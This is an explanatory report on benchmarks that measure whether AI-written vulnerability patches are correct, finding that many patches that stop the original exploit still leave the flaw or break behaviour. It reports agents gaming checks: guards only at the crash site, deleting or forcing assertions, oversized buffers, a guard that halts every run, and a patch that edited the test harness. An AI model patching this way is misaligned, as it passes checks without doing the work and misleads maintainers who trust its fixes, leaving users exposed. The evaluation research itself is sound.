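An agent graded by its own exploit writes both the attack and the defence, so it can succeed with an easy crash and a patch that fits only that crash. Failing the fourth check doesn't show whether this happened. Shi and colleagues note that one root cause can produce several different crashes, so an agent that stopped one crash but left the cause in place would fail the check, just as an agent that properly repaired an unrelated flaw would.

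Running the agent's exploit on the officially fixed version would help distinguish these cases. If the official fix stops that exploit too, the two exploits probably share a cause and the agent's patch is incomplete. If the exploit still works, the agent has probably found another flaw. Vals AI uses this comparison to grade exploits in CyberBench, where an exploit counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

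Later models did much better on the third check, but many of the patches that passed it still failed the fourth. GPT-5.4 passed the first three checks in 65.9% of tasks, but only about a third of those patches also stopped the benchmark's exploit. For Opus 4.6, about 40% of the patches that passed the first three checks also stopped the exploit, with or without the cost limit.

CyberBench has results for newer models. In its patching tasks, the agent receives the original exploit, so it is clear which exploit the patch must stop. The grader compiles the patched program, reruns the exploit and compares the program's behaviour on hidden inputs with that of the maintainers' fixed version. The model Wonder led the November 2026 ranking with 80.4%. That score isn't comparable with any column of the table above because it combines patching with exploit writing, and Vals AI counts a refusal to attempt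 a task as a failure.

In one CyberBench task, rerunning the exploit caught a superficial repair. The flaw was in libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, which kept using memory after releasing it. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed how the code in one file looked up names, and its patch failed the security check. GPT-5.5 passed by changing how the parser, in another file, managed the lifetime of its data.

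Other superficial repairs also pass the checks. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of the patches in their experiments only added a guard where the sanitizer had reported the crash and left the underlying defect in place. Those that passed the checks counted as successes.

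## How many patches that stop the original exploit are still wrong?

Counting superficial repairs like these requires a stricter check than rerunning the exploit. In April 2025, Meta released AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 flaws in C and C++ projects, taken from the ARVO collection. It checks patches by fuzzing and comparing program states.

Fuzzing means feeding a program many partly random inputs and watching for crashes. OSS-Fuzz found all these flaws by fuzzing, so each came with a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test. Once a patch stops the original exploit, Meta runs the same harness on the patched program for ten minutes.

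The comparison runs the patched program and the officially fixed one on the same inputs. The two patches may have changed different functions, so a script finds the nearest point in the call chain above both changes. After the patched code returns, it compares the arguments, return values and local variables at that point. It runs each input three times and ignores values that vary between runs.

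Meta tried these checks on patches for 113 of the easier flaws. A simple patch generator gave a language model the crash report and prompted it to rewrite one of the functions listed there. Whichever model it used, the generator produced a patch that stopped the exploit for about 60% of the flaws, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also passed the fuzzing and the comparison. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, the rate fell from 61.1% to 5.3%. The models and the generator are now obsolete, so these numbers are mostly of historical interest.

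Security experts manually reviewed 44 patches by the model Llama 4 Maverick that had stopped the exploit and passed fuzzing, and judged 39 of them wrong. The state comparison rejected 32 of those 39 and accepted all five correct patches.

Comparing internal states can also reject good patches, because two programs can do the same job in different ways. In the customer lookup, one correct patch might keep the typed name in a local variable, while another puts it straight into a list of query parameters. Both return Ms O'Brien's record, but a script that compares local variables would report a difference. The review found no false rejections, but it included only five correct patches. A check that wrongly failed 45% of good patches would still pass all five about one time in 20.

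### From 34% to 97.3%

Agents then improved quickly, at least at stopping the original exploit. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a working exploit and tested their patches only against that exploit. The best score was 34.0% on 200 flaws. A year later, *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol on a 300-flaw version of SEC-bench, and the agent passed 97.3%.

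Shen and colleagues doubted that this score meant agents could repair nearly any known memory flaw, partly because the agents may have remembered the official fixes and partly because of where they patched the code. A crash report lists the functions that were running when the program crashed, known as the crash stack, and 81% of Codex's patches changed one of them. For 92 of the 300 flaws, the developers had made their own fix outside the crash stack, yet 64% of Codex's patches for those flaws changed a function on the stack and still passed.

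A patch at the crash site can be correct, but a program often crashes some time after the mistake. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (Shen, Kolluri and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in the image library LibTIFF. One function writes past the end of its buffer, but the crash comes later, in a cleanup routine that many other functions share. The routine can't detect that the memory it receives is corrupt, and changing it would affect all the other functions that use it.

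### A miscount in mruby

CVE-2022-1276, one of the SEC-bench flaws, shows how a patch at the crash site can pass and still be wrong. The flaw is in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. The mruby compiler turns a script into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. The compiler passes a function call's arguments one by one if there are up to 14, but it must pack 15 or more into an array, which the virtual machine is built to read.

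The compiler miscounted the arguments for certain assignments. These assignments add two extra arguments, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in all, but the compiler started packing only at 14 ordinary arguments. When the virtual machine received 15 arguments, it treated the first unpacked value as the address of an array and read memory outside its bounds. The developers changed the compiler to pack at 13 too, and their commit message on GitHub's *codegen.c* page gives the two extra arguments as the reason. The official record, NIST's *CVE-2022-1276 Detail* (2022), lists only `mrb_get_args`, the virtual machine function where the bad read happens.

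The agent's patch added a check at the crash site that the value is an array, which stopped the original exploit, but it did not change the compiler. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way without the check, so a similar assignment to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still reads out of bounds.

The miscount also does harm without causing a crash. If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as if it were the whole list of arguments, so the script continues with the wrong values. Trying more exploits could reveal the unguarded routines, but a sanitizer will never report wrong values.

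### How PatchBench checks a patch

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues published in September 2026, tests for both kinds of failure with 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. The researchers chose flaws from ARVO whose official fix lay outside the crash stack, moved them into newer versions of the projects, and altered the surrounding code so that a memorized fix would no longer fit.

They also checked every reference patch by hand, removed unrelated changes, and dropped tasks whose official fix didn't address the root cause. For example, the commit that ARVO had recorded as the repair for a flaw in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted. That stopped the exploit, so the case had passed the usual before-and-after rerun even though the flaw remained.

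Testing a patch then requires many inputs besides the original exploit. For each task, ConcFuzz, the fuzzer from the LibTIFF study, starts from that exploit and runs for ten minutes. It follows the exploit's route through the program up to some branching point and then varies the input, so that some runs stay on the route and others leave it. This produces both variants of the exploit and harmless inputs that pass through the code a patch is likely to change. An ordinary fuzzer then runs for another ten minutes to reach other parts of the program. ConcFuzz found most of the new variants, a median of 33 per flaw compared with 4 from the ordinary fuzzer.

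The researchers run every input on the vulnerable program and on a version with the reference patch. An input joins the crashing set if it triggers the reported error in the vulnerable version but not in the patched one. It joins the benign set if it triggers no sanitizer error in either.

An agent's patch has to meet four conditions:

- **Security:** no input in the crashing set, which includes the original exploit, triggers a sanitizer error. The program may refuse the input or handle it properly.
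- **No new errors:** no input in the benign set triggers a sanitizer error.
- **Same output:** for each benign input, the program produces the same output as the reference-patched program.
- **Unit tests:** the program passes every one of the project's tests that the reference-patched program passes.

The last three make up what the researchers call semantic validation. "Output" here means what the program finally produces, such as decoded values or files, so a patch may compute it differently from the reference patch. This avoids the main problem with comparing local variables. The standard is the repaired program rather than the vulnerable one because a correct fix sometimes has to change the output, as in mruby.

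### Results for 11 agents

Each agent received the source code, the crash report and the original exploit, and it could compile the program and rerun the exploit as it worked. The spending limit was $5 per task, except for one system that ran four parts at $5 each. On average, the agents stopped the original exploit in 83.1% of tasks but met all four conditions in only 45.3%. Judging patches by the exploit alone therefore makes the success rate 1.83 times as high.

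The published rates work out to 1,948 patches that stopped the original exploit. Of these, 886 (45%) failed at least one of the stricter checks.

The table shows seven of the 11 agents. OpenHands is an open-source agent that can run different models, while Atlantis and RoboDuck are specialised repair systems built for a US government competition. The first four columns of figures are percentages of all 213 tasks, and the last is a percentage of the patches that stopped the original exploit.

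| Agent | Original exploit stopped | Whole crashing set stopped | Semantic checks passed | Solved | Exploit-stopping patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 70.9 | 59.2 | 39 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 70.0 | 58.2 | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 68.1 | 56.8 | 42 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 48.4 | 47 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 44.1 | 43 |
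| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 56.8 | 42.3 | 56 |
| RoboDuck | 46.5 | 39.9 | 51.6 | 29.6 | 36 |

Ranking agents only by how often their patches stop the original exploit would put some agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 ranks fourth of the 11 by that measure, less than two points behind the leader, but eighth by tasks solved. OpenHands stopped far fewer exploits with Gemini 3.5 Flash than with GPT-5, but solved slightly more tasks.

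RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its patches that stopped the exploit were wrong least often, at a rate slightly lower than Codex's. One likely reason is that RoboDuck lets the model end a run when it isn't confident.

The original exploit does little to distinguish the strong agents from one another, which isn't surprising, because they could keep working until it failed. The final rerun mostly repeated a check their patches had already passed. Raising the spending limit to $25 only increased Codex's score from 59.2% to 61.5%. Sixty-seven of the tasks were solved by none of the 11 agents.

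Many repair tools run both the exploit and the project's tests. Shen and colleagues don't report how many patches passed both, but the number can be estimated closely from their figures. Codex stopped the original exploit in 207 tasks and passed the unit tests in 191, so it did both in between 185 and 191. It solved 126 tasks, so between 32% and 34% of the patches that passed both checks were wrong, compared with 39% of those that stopped the exploit. For the next two agents in the table, the share that passed both checks but were wrong is between 29% and 32%. Ordinary test suites might catch fewer wrong patches, because the tests in this study come from newer versions of the projects and some may have been added with the original fix.

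### Still open to attack, or changed in behaviour

Some wrong patches leave an attack working, while others stop every known attack but change what the program does. Subtracting the number of solved tasks from the number that passed each half of the validation gives a count of each kind, provided that runs without a patch don't distort the figures.

Runs that produce no patch seem to count as passes in the check for new sanitizer errors, and some probably count as having preserved the program's behaviour. Shen and colleagues give no rule for scoring such runs, but the results for Buttercup, another system from the competition, suggest this. Buttercup produced no patch in 23.5% of tasks and still passed the check in 211 of 213. An unchanged program must pass, because the benign set contains only inputs that cause no error in the vulnerable version.

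For the three leading agents this hardly matters, since each failed to stop the original exploit in at most six tasks. Their 213 tasks divide as follows:

| Agent | Solved | Attacks stopped, behaviour changed | Behaviour preserved, an attack works | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 126 | 48 | 25 | 14 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 124 | 49 | 25 | 15 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 121 | 40 | 24 | 28 |

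These agents were nearly twice as likely to write a patch that stopped the attacks but changed the program's behaviour as one that preserved the behaviour but failed to stop the attacks. That fits how they worked, since they could rerun an exploit but had no list of correct outputs.

All 886 wrong patches from the 11 agents stopped the original exploit, so they can be divided without this difficulty. At least one exploit variant still worked against 405 of them. The other 481 stopped every exploit in the crashing set and failed only the semantic checks. A grader who ran only that set would have accepted 1,543 patches, of which those 481 (31%) were wrong.

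The agents failed the output comparison more often than any other semantic check. On average, they passed it in 75.5% of tasks, compared with 79.9% for the unit tests and 95.7% for the check for new sanitizer errors. Without the output comparison, the average solved rate would have been 8.1 points higher.

Eighteen of Codex's patches failed only the output comparison. The researchers read all of them and concluded that none had properly fixed the vulnerability. The patches stopped every input in the crashing set, so the changed output was the only sign of a problem. The table therefore doesn't fully separate security failures from behaviour failures, and some patches in the "attacks stopped" column have probably left the root cause in place.

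### Four ways to stop an exploit without a proper fix

Shen and colleagues found four recurring patterns among the patches that stopped the original exploit but failed validation. In the most common, the agent adds a local check or adjustment where the crash occurred, but other inputs bypass it. This pattern accounts for 41 of Codex's 81 such patches and 47 of Claude Code's 87. For example, in RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same malformed values into different arrays and overflowed those.

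Sometimes the agent changes the wrong code and its patch stops all the crashes, but the program produces wrong results. Assimp, a library for reading 3D models, had a loop that skipped invalid faces of a model without advancing its counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter. This prevented the overflow, but the patched program returned a different number of faces than the correctly repaired version.

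Agents also delete the code that crashes. This can be the right fix, for instance when a program frees the same memory twice and the second free should be removed. But in nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup stopped an overflow by removing the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections, so nDPI could no longer extract that information.

The least common mistake is a check so broad that it blocks legitimate inputs, as the apostrophe rule does in the customer lookup. In *CodeMechanic*, Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme example from their own tool, which inserts guards that can shut a program down just before a dangerous memory access. In one case, the program was about to read position `i` of a text, and the guard let it continue only if `i` was less than `i`, which is never true. The patch stopped the exploit because it ended every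 run that reached that point.

### Which flaws the 45% applies to

The factor of 1.83 does not apply to AI patches in general, because PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix lies away from the crash, and a patch at the crash site is most likely to be wrong for these flaws. In SEC-bench, 92 of 300 flaws are of this kind. If 45% of the exploit-stopping patches for those 92 were wrong and every other patch were right, about 14% of all exploit-stopping patches would be wrong.

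Not all of the other patches are correct, though. Zheng and colleagues read the patches that two existing tools, PatchAgent and San2Patch, had written for 101 ARVO flaws, which were not chosen by the location of the fix. PatchAgent stopped the exploit for 36 flaws, but 13 of those patches (36%) broke the program's intended functions. San2Patch stopped the exploit for 45 flaws, and 28 of those patches (62%) broke intended functions. One PatchAgent patch edited the harness that feeds inputs to the vulnerable video library and left the library itself unchanged.

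This standard was lenient because a patch could count as acceptable without fixing related problems that the developers' repair had fixed. But both tools ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than those leading PatchBench, and the reviewers had a competing tool. A good estimate for current agents would require applying PatchBench's checks to flaws selected without regard to the crash stack.

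PatchBench probably misses some wrong patches, because twenty minutes of fuzzing can't reach every path through a program. When Shen and colleagues read the accepted patches, they found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's only partly fixed the root cause. Counting Codex's nine such patches as wrong would raise the share of its exploit-stopping patches that are wrong from 39% to 43%.

False rejections would push the figure the other way. A patch can differ from the reference without being wrong, and a "benign" input in PatchBench is any input that causes no sanitizer error, so it may be meaningless data that no user would send. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports how hard such differences can be to judge. The tool PatchDiff compared 877 patches for ordinary Python bugs with the official fixes and flagged 260 for behaving differently. Reviewers examined 77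 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and four right. They couldn't decide about the other 51, sometimes because nobody had specified the right result for an input and sometimes because the official fix had changed something by accident.

PatchBench's hand-checked reference patches should reduce this problem. The review of Codex's 18 patches found no false alarms, but it covered only one agent and one of the checks.

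A maintainer facing a new flaw has no reference patch to compare with. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one, but they acknowledge that this can't account for behaviour that a correct patch should change. In mruby, for example, the vulnerable program runs without crashing but uses the wrong values when the first of the 13 arguments is an array. The agent's patch preserves that result and would pass the comparison, while the developers' fix corrects it and would fail.

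## What do the maintainers' own tests catch that the exploit misses?

The mruby miscount is hard to catch automatically because neither the exploit nor the vulnerable program shows the correct result. Someone has to specify that result, and maintainers often do so in the test they add with a fix. Such a test can fail a patch that stops the crash but leaves the program giving a wrong answer.

Yu and colleagues examined how the developers of 20 C and C++ projects write these tests. The developers usually start from the exploit and add the expected result in one of three forms, depending on the type of program.

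Eleven of the projects read a file or some other input and print a result. Their developers run the repaired program on the exploit, save what it prints, and write a test that requires the same output. For Exiv2, which reads the metadata in pictures and videos, one test opens the file that used to crash the program. It checks the exit code, the printed text and the error message, which must state that the file contains no Exif data. Several projects, including PHP, have scripts that record the expected output automatically.

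Four projects are libraries, which other programs use by calling their functions, and their tests check intermediate values. An exploit for a library is a small program that makes a series of calls, and the developers add a check after each one. In HDF5, a library for storing scientific data, the exploit selects part of a data grid, erases the grid's dimensions, and then asks for a list of the selected blocks. The last call caused the crash. The test makes the same calls and requires the last one to return an error code.

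The other five projects run scripts, so the exploit is a script too. The developers write the expected result into that script as an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if a condition doesn't hold. For example, the Python interpreter used to crash on `sys.remote_exec(0, None)`, which passes `None` instead of a script's name. The test makes that call and checks that it raises a `TypeError`, Python's error for a value of the wrong type, then repeats the check with the number 123 in place of `None`.

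### Two patches for PHP's `range()`

PHP's `range()` function, which rejected valid input after an automated repair, shows what a test's expected result adds. It returns the list of values between two endpoints, so `range(1, 4)` gives the numbers 1 to 4 and `range('a', 'd')` gives the letters a to d. The endpoints can also be of different types, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, where one is a decimal number and the other is text containing a digit. PHP's *Define proper semantics for range() function* specifies that if either endpoint is a decimal, PHP converts both to decimals and returns a list of decimals.

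PHP identifies each type by a number: 5 for decimals, 6 for text and 7 for arrays. When at least one endpoint's type number was 6 or more, `range()` added the two type numbers. A sum below 12 meant one endpoint wasn't text, so the function treated both as numbers. Otherwise it read both as text. But the type numbers for a decimal and an array also add up to 12, just as those for two texts do, so with that combination the function read the decimal as text, and PHP crashed.

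Le and colleagues use the same example but take the 7 to mean a real array and give the exploit as `range(9.9, [])`, which is probably a mistake. PHP's documentation says that `range()` now throws a `TypeError` when given an array, and the release notes for version 8.3.3, reposted by Linux Compatible, list the crashing call as `range(9.9, '0')`. The function apparently uses 7 internally as the label for a single digit in quotation marks. The maintainers' test makes this same call, so it adds only an expected answer to the exploit's input.

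The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each endpoint. With their fix, the call returns ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The repair tool kept the sum and inserted two checks just before the line that reads the endpoints as text. These checks make PHP raise an error if either endpoint isn't text.

Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. The tool's checks come immediately before the faulty read, so they reject only calls that would otherwise have misread memory, and the old tests probably don't contain such a call. The maintainers' test does, and it lists the ten numbers the call should return. The tool's patch fails this test because it rejects the call instead of returning those numbers.

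The tool's patch prevents the dangerous read, and anyone who makes the call gets an error message where PHP used to crash. The patch is still wrong, because PHP promises to support the call, but failing a maintainers' test does not by itself mean that an attacker can still exploit the flaw. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the exploit but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance, which seems too harsh a judgment here.

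### 209 flaws with a maintainers' test

Yu and colleagues built PVBench to find out how common such patches are, and published it in March 2026. It contains 209 flaws from the 20 projects, and each flaw comes with an exploit, the old test suite and at least one maintainers' test. They left out fixes that also added a feature, since the new test might then check something the vulnerable program was never meant to do. Many of the old suites are large. PHP's has about 18,700 tests, and the suite for LLVM, a toolkit for building compilers, has about 128,700.

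Three repair systems, each running on GPT-4.1 and on Claude Sonnet 4, made five attempts at every flaw, 6,270 in all. These produced 2,952 patches that stopped the exploit and passed the old tests, but 1,250 of them (42.3%) failed the maintainers' test.

| System | Model | Patches that passed the exploit check and old tests | Of these, failed the maintainers' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 (40%) |
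| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 (42%) |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 (50%) |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 (48%) |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 (32%) |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 (42%) |

The results varied more between flaws than between systems. For 65 flaws, every plausible patch (one that passed the first two checks) also passed the maintainers' test. For 59, every plausible patch failed it, so a developer who ran all the systems repeatedly and picked any of these patches would have picked a bad one. Another 71 flaws had some plausible patches that passed and some that failed, and 14 had no plausible patches.

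Part of the reason may be that the standard fix for some types of flaw is easy to apply in the wrong place. When a program crashes because it used an empty reference, the obvious repair is to check for one at that point, and patches for these flaws often failed the maintainers' tests. Patches for integer overflows, where a number grows too large for its storage, did better. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because developers often make the same obvious repair, switching to a larger number type.

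They also compared the 1,250 failing patches with the developers' fixes. Of the failing patches, 680 (54%) changed the right part of the code but violated the program's specification, as the `range()` patch did. Another 515 (41%) changed a different function than the developers did, and 55 (4%) were poorly coded.

A flaw in Python's `ast` module illustrates the second group. The module represents source code as a tree of objects, and each class of object must have a list called `_fields` that names its parts. The exploit deleted this list and then created an object, which crashed Python. The crash occurred in a general-purpose function that looks for an item in a sequence, and the repair tool added a check to that function. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object, so that Python raises an error if the list is missing. With the tool's patch, the creation code still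 treats the mandatory list as optional.

One of the poorly coded patches was for LLVM. It tried to detect an overflow by adding a positive size to a starting position and checking that the sum was larger than the starting position. But C++ allows a compiler to assume that such additions never overflow. The check would then always be true, so the compiler may delete it. The developers instead used a function designed to report overflows.

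### Three generations of Claude

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from the spring of 2025. In October 2026, Le and colleagues compared two later models with Claude Sonnet 4 on their own set of 112 bugs, from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. All the models used the same open-source agent, OpenCode, and received a description of the bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the exploit. Changing what the agent receives can change the scores considerably. The researchers ran each exploit ten times on the patched program, in case it worked only occasionally.

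| Model | Exploit stopped | Old tests passed | Maintainers' test passed | Exploit-stopping patches that failed the maintainers' test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (44%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (33%) |

The old tests put the weakest model first, although with one run per model the difference of three cases means little.

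From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the share of bugs on which the patch passed the maintainers' test rose by 17 percentage points, while the share on which it stopped the exploit rose by 12.5. Le and colleagues write that scores on the maintainers' tests improved much more slowly than scores on the exploit, but this is true only if improvement is measured as the percentage drop in failures. Failures on the exploit fell by more than half, from 25 to 11, while failures on the maintainers' tests fell by less than a third, from 63 to 44.

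A better-supported conclusion is that stopping the exploit has become too easy a test to measure progress. Opus 4.7 stopped the exploit in six more cases than Sonnet 4.5 but passed the maintainers' test in 14 more. Anyone who judged the patches only by the exploit would have missed most of the improvement and thought the problem was nearly solved.

The gap was widest in C and C++. In those languages, 14 of the 23 Sonnet 4.0 patches that stopped the exploit (61%) failed the maintainers' tests, compared with 17 of 43 (40%) in Go and 7 of 21 (33%) in Rust. The samples are small, and the projects differ in more than their language.

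Patches that passed the maintainers' test almost always stopped the original exploit too, but patches that stopped the exploit often failed the test. Among the 734 outcomes Le and colleagues counted across all their experiments, only one patch passed the test while the exploit still worked. That total includes some runs more than once, because Sonnet 4.0's standard run was the baseline in several comparisons. The published rates imply about 535 separate runs, in which about 256 patches passed the maintainers' test.

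This is to be expected when developers build the test from the exploit. Rerunning the original exploit adds very little when a good maintainers' test is already available. Many fixes come without such a test, though, and both research groups chose only flaws that had one. Projects that add tests to their fixes are probably better maintained than most, so the failure rates may not carry over to other projects.

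### Could the failing patches be right?

A maintainers' test describes one acceptable result, but there may be others. When developers record the repaired program's output, they record everything it prints, including details unrelated to the flaw. The Exiv2 test would fail a patch that safely refused the same file with a differently worded message, and the Python test would fail one that raised a `ValueError` instead of a `TypeError`.

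Some of these details matter. Other programs may handle a `TypeError`, for instance, and would stop working if Python raised a different exception. But the exact wording of an error message often depends on how one developer happened to write the fix, and an AI system that hasn't seen the fix can't be expected to guess it.

Le and colleagues accept that some maintainers' tests may be too narrow and fail correct patches, so they describe the pass rate as a lower bound on the real quality of patches. Yu and colleagues describe the same kind of rate as an upper bound, because wrong patches can pass. If both errors occur, the rate isn't a bound in either direction.

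Only the second error has been measured. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed the maintainers' tests in PVBench and compared them with the developers' fixes:

| Verdict | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 | 74% |
| Correct, but harder to understand or maintain | 208 | 12% |
| Correct, but needs more time or memory | 56 | 3% |
| Gets around a check without repairing the flaw | 172 | 10% |

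To count as equivalent, a patch had to change the same function as the developers' fix, follow the same logic and be as efficient. Some of the slower patches were only slightly worse. One patch for Python cleared every slot in a newly created structure, while the developers' fix only recorded how many slots were in use.

The 172 patches in the last row are wrong despite passing every test. Some allocated far more memory than the program needed, so reading or writing past the intended end no longer caused a crash. Others deleted an assertion that had been stopping the program, or changed a variable just before it so that the assertion would always hold.

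This review covered only accepted patches, so it can't measure how many good patches the tests rejected. The separate comparison of the 1,250 rejected patches doesn't measure this either, because the reviewers sorted them into three kinds of error and had no category for a sound patch that failed over an unimportant detail. They also blamed a mistaken root cause whenever a patch changed a different function from the developers' fix, although some flaws can be repaired in more than one place.

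It is still possible to work out how much the objection could matter. Let $f$ be the share of the 1,250 rejections that were mistaken. Adding the 172 wrong patches that passed gives the true share of wrong patches among the 2,952 that had stopped the exploit and passed the old tests:

$$\frac{1250\,(1-f)+172}{2952}$$

If every rejection was justified, 48% of the patches were wrong. If half the rejections were mistaken, 27% were wrong. The figure would fall to 10% only if about nine in ten rejections were mistaken, which is hard to believe given examples like `range()`. So the objection casts doubt on the exact figure of 42.3%, but not on the finding that many patches that pass both ordinary checks are wrong.

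PatchBench's similar figure of 45% is not conclusive, because its output comparison also uses the official fix as the standard and could reject some of the same valid alternatives.

### How PatchEval loosened its tests

PatchEval's history is direct evidence that tests of this kind can reject good patches. The original version, from November 2025, had running environments for 230 flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python code. Wei and colleagues used public exploit tests for 192 of these flaws, looking first among the tests that developers had committed with their fixes, and wrote the tests for the other 38 themselves.

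Their before-and-after rule guarantees that a test accepts the official fix, but the test can still reject every other correct fix. Wei and colleagues listed the possibility that a wrong patch might pass the tests as a weakness of their study, but didn't mention that a correct one might fail.

The best system in the study repaired 53 of the 230 flaws (23%), and 132 were not repaired by any of the 13 systems. Some of those were no doubt difficult, but a test that accepts only one implementation can make an easy flaw look too hard for the systems.

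In July 2026, the project released PatchEval-Verified, a revision covering the same 230 flaws. Its own description, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports that some of the tests taken from software projects had been "tied too closely to particular patch implementations". The revised tests are meant to check whether the vulnerability is still exploitable, however the patch fixes it. For the customer lookup, such a test would check only that the attack doesn't return other customers' records, whatever else the page returns.

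Scores on the revised version are much higher. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol repaired 193 flaws (84%), and the lowest of the nine listed results was 144 (63%). The 13 systems in the original study together repaired 98 different flaws, so Codex repaired at least 95 that none of them had.

It is unclear how much of this increase comes from the revised tests and how much from better models. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* doesn't give the number of revised tests, and none of the models it lists were evaluated in the original study. Running one of the 2025 models on both versions would separate the two effects, as would grading the same patches with the old and new tests.

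The revision also made some tests stricter. According to its description, the original official fix may not fully repair the flaw as now tested, so it can fail. The 2025 rule would have kept a test that the official fix failed out of the benchmark. These possible failures suggest that some developers' fixes were incomplete, in which case a maintainers' test recorded from the repaired program may have preserved the mistake.

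A test can be loosened too far, however. If a revised test for `range()` checked only that PHP no longer crashed, the repair tool's patch would pass again. A better test would check only the parts of the expected result that the program's documentation specifies. PHP's published rule requires a list of decimals for `range(9.9, '0')`, so a test can fairly require one. Requiring particular wording in an Exiv2 error message would be harder to justify.

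Separating the two takes human judgement, and a new flaw usually has no maintainers' test yet, because developers tend to write the test along with the fix. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend their method for evaluating repair tools rather than for use inside them. But developers can sometimes tell what the correct behaviour is before they have a fix. Anyone who had read PHP's rule could have written the test for `range(9.9, '0')` as soon as the crash report arrived, and then used it to judge any patch an AI system proposed.

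## If a patch stops one exploit, does it stop the next?

A test that maintainers build from the original exploit follows the same path through the program as that exploit. Other paths may lead to the same flaw, and a patch can block one while leaving the rest open.

The Java library plexus-utils, which the Maven build system relies on, had a patch like this for nine years. One of its functions unpacks archives into a folder the caller chooses. A file name in an archive can contain `..`, which means "go up one folder", so an attacker could prepare an archive whose files would be unpacked outside the chosen folder. In 2016, the developers added a check that works out each file's destination path and rejects the file unless that path starts with the chosen folder's path.

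As Iranmanesh and colleagues explain, the check compares characters, not folder names. If the chosen folder is `/data/inbox`, the path of any file in `/data/inbox-old` also starts with `/data/inbox`, so the check allows it. In November 2025, the developers fixed this by comparing the path with `/data/inbox/`, whose final slash marks the end of the folder name.

| Where the file would land | Inside the chosen folder? | 2016 check | 2025 check |
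|---|---|---|---|
| `/data/inbox/june/report.txt` | yes | allows | allows |
| `/data/report.txt` | no | refuses | refuses |
| `/report.txt` | no | refuses | refuses |
| `/data/inbox-old/report.txt` | no | allows | refuses |

A tester who reran the original exploit would have approved the 2016 fix. So would a tester who tried a hundred variants that went up two folders, three folders and so on, because none of those paths starts with the folder's path. Extra exploits help only if they test what the patch gets wrong, and the tester doesn't know in advance what that is.

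INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67030* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the remaining gap 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The commit record in openSUSE's *File plexus-utils-CVE-2025-67030.patch of Package plexus-utils* (2025) lists GitHub's Copilot coding agent as the author of the fix. The commit also adds four tests. Three attack the function, one of them through a neighbouring folder with a similar name, and the fourth unpacks an ordinary archive. The attack tests pass if unpacking fails with any error, whatever its wording, and no file appears outside the target folder.

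### Incomplete fixes by developers

Attackers use such gaps. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's developers have a fix. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) reviewed the 24 zero-days that researchers caught in use in 2020. Six were closely related to flaws already public. Stone, who worked on Google's Project Zero security team, writes that vendors often blocked only the path shown in the exploit.

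One series of attacks exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer's old script engine, which lost track of certain variables and freed memory that a script could still use. Microsoft's patch for an attack discovered in September 2019 didn't stop the exploit it used. A second patch, in November, stopped that exploit and one variant. By January 2020, attackers had another working variant, which differed only in how the script referred to the data passed to a function. Rerunning the original exploit would have shown that the September patch failed, but not that the November patch was incomplete.

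Some fixes don't stop even the first exploit. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), who compiled the *x.js* collection of exploits for Node.js packages, found two packages whose latest releases were still exploitable although their security advisories listed them as patched.

Stone (2022) found that at least nine of the 18 zero-days in the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that developers had already patched. Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* puts the full-year figure at 17 of 41. These numbers don't show how often patches are incomplete, because they are fractions of successful attacks, not of patches. They also include other failures, such as two of the nine flaws that developers had fixed before later losing the fix.

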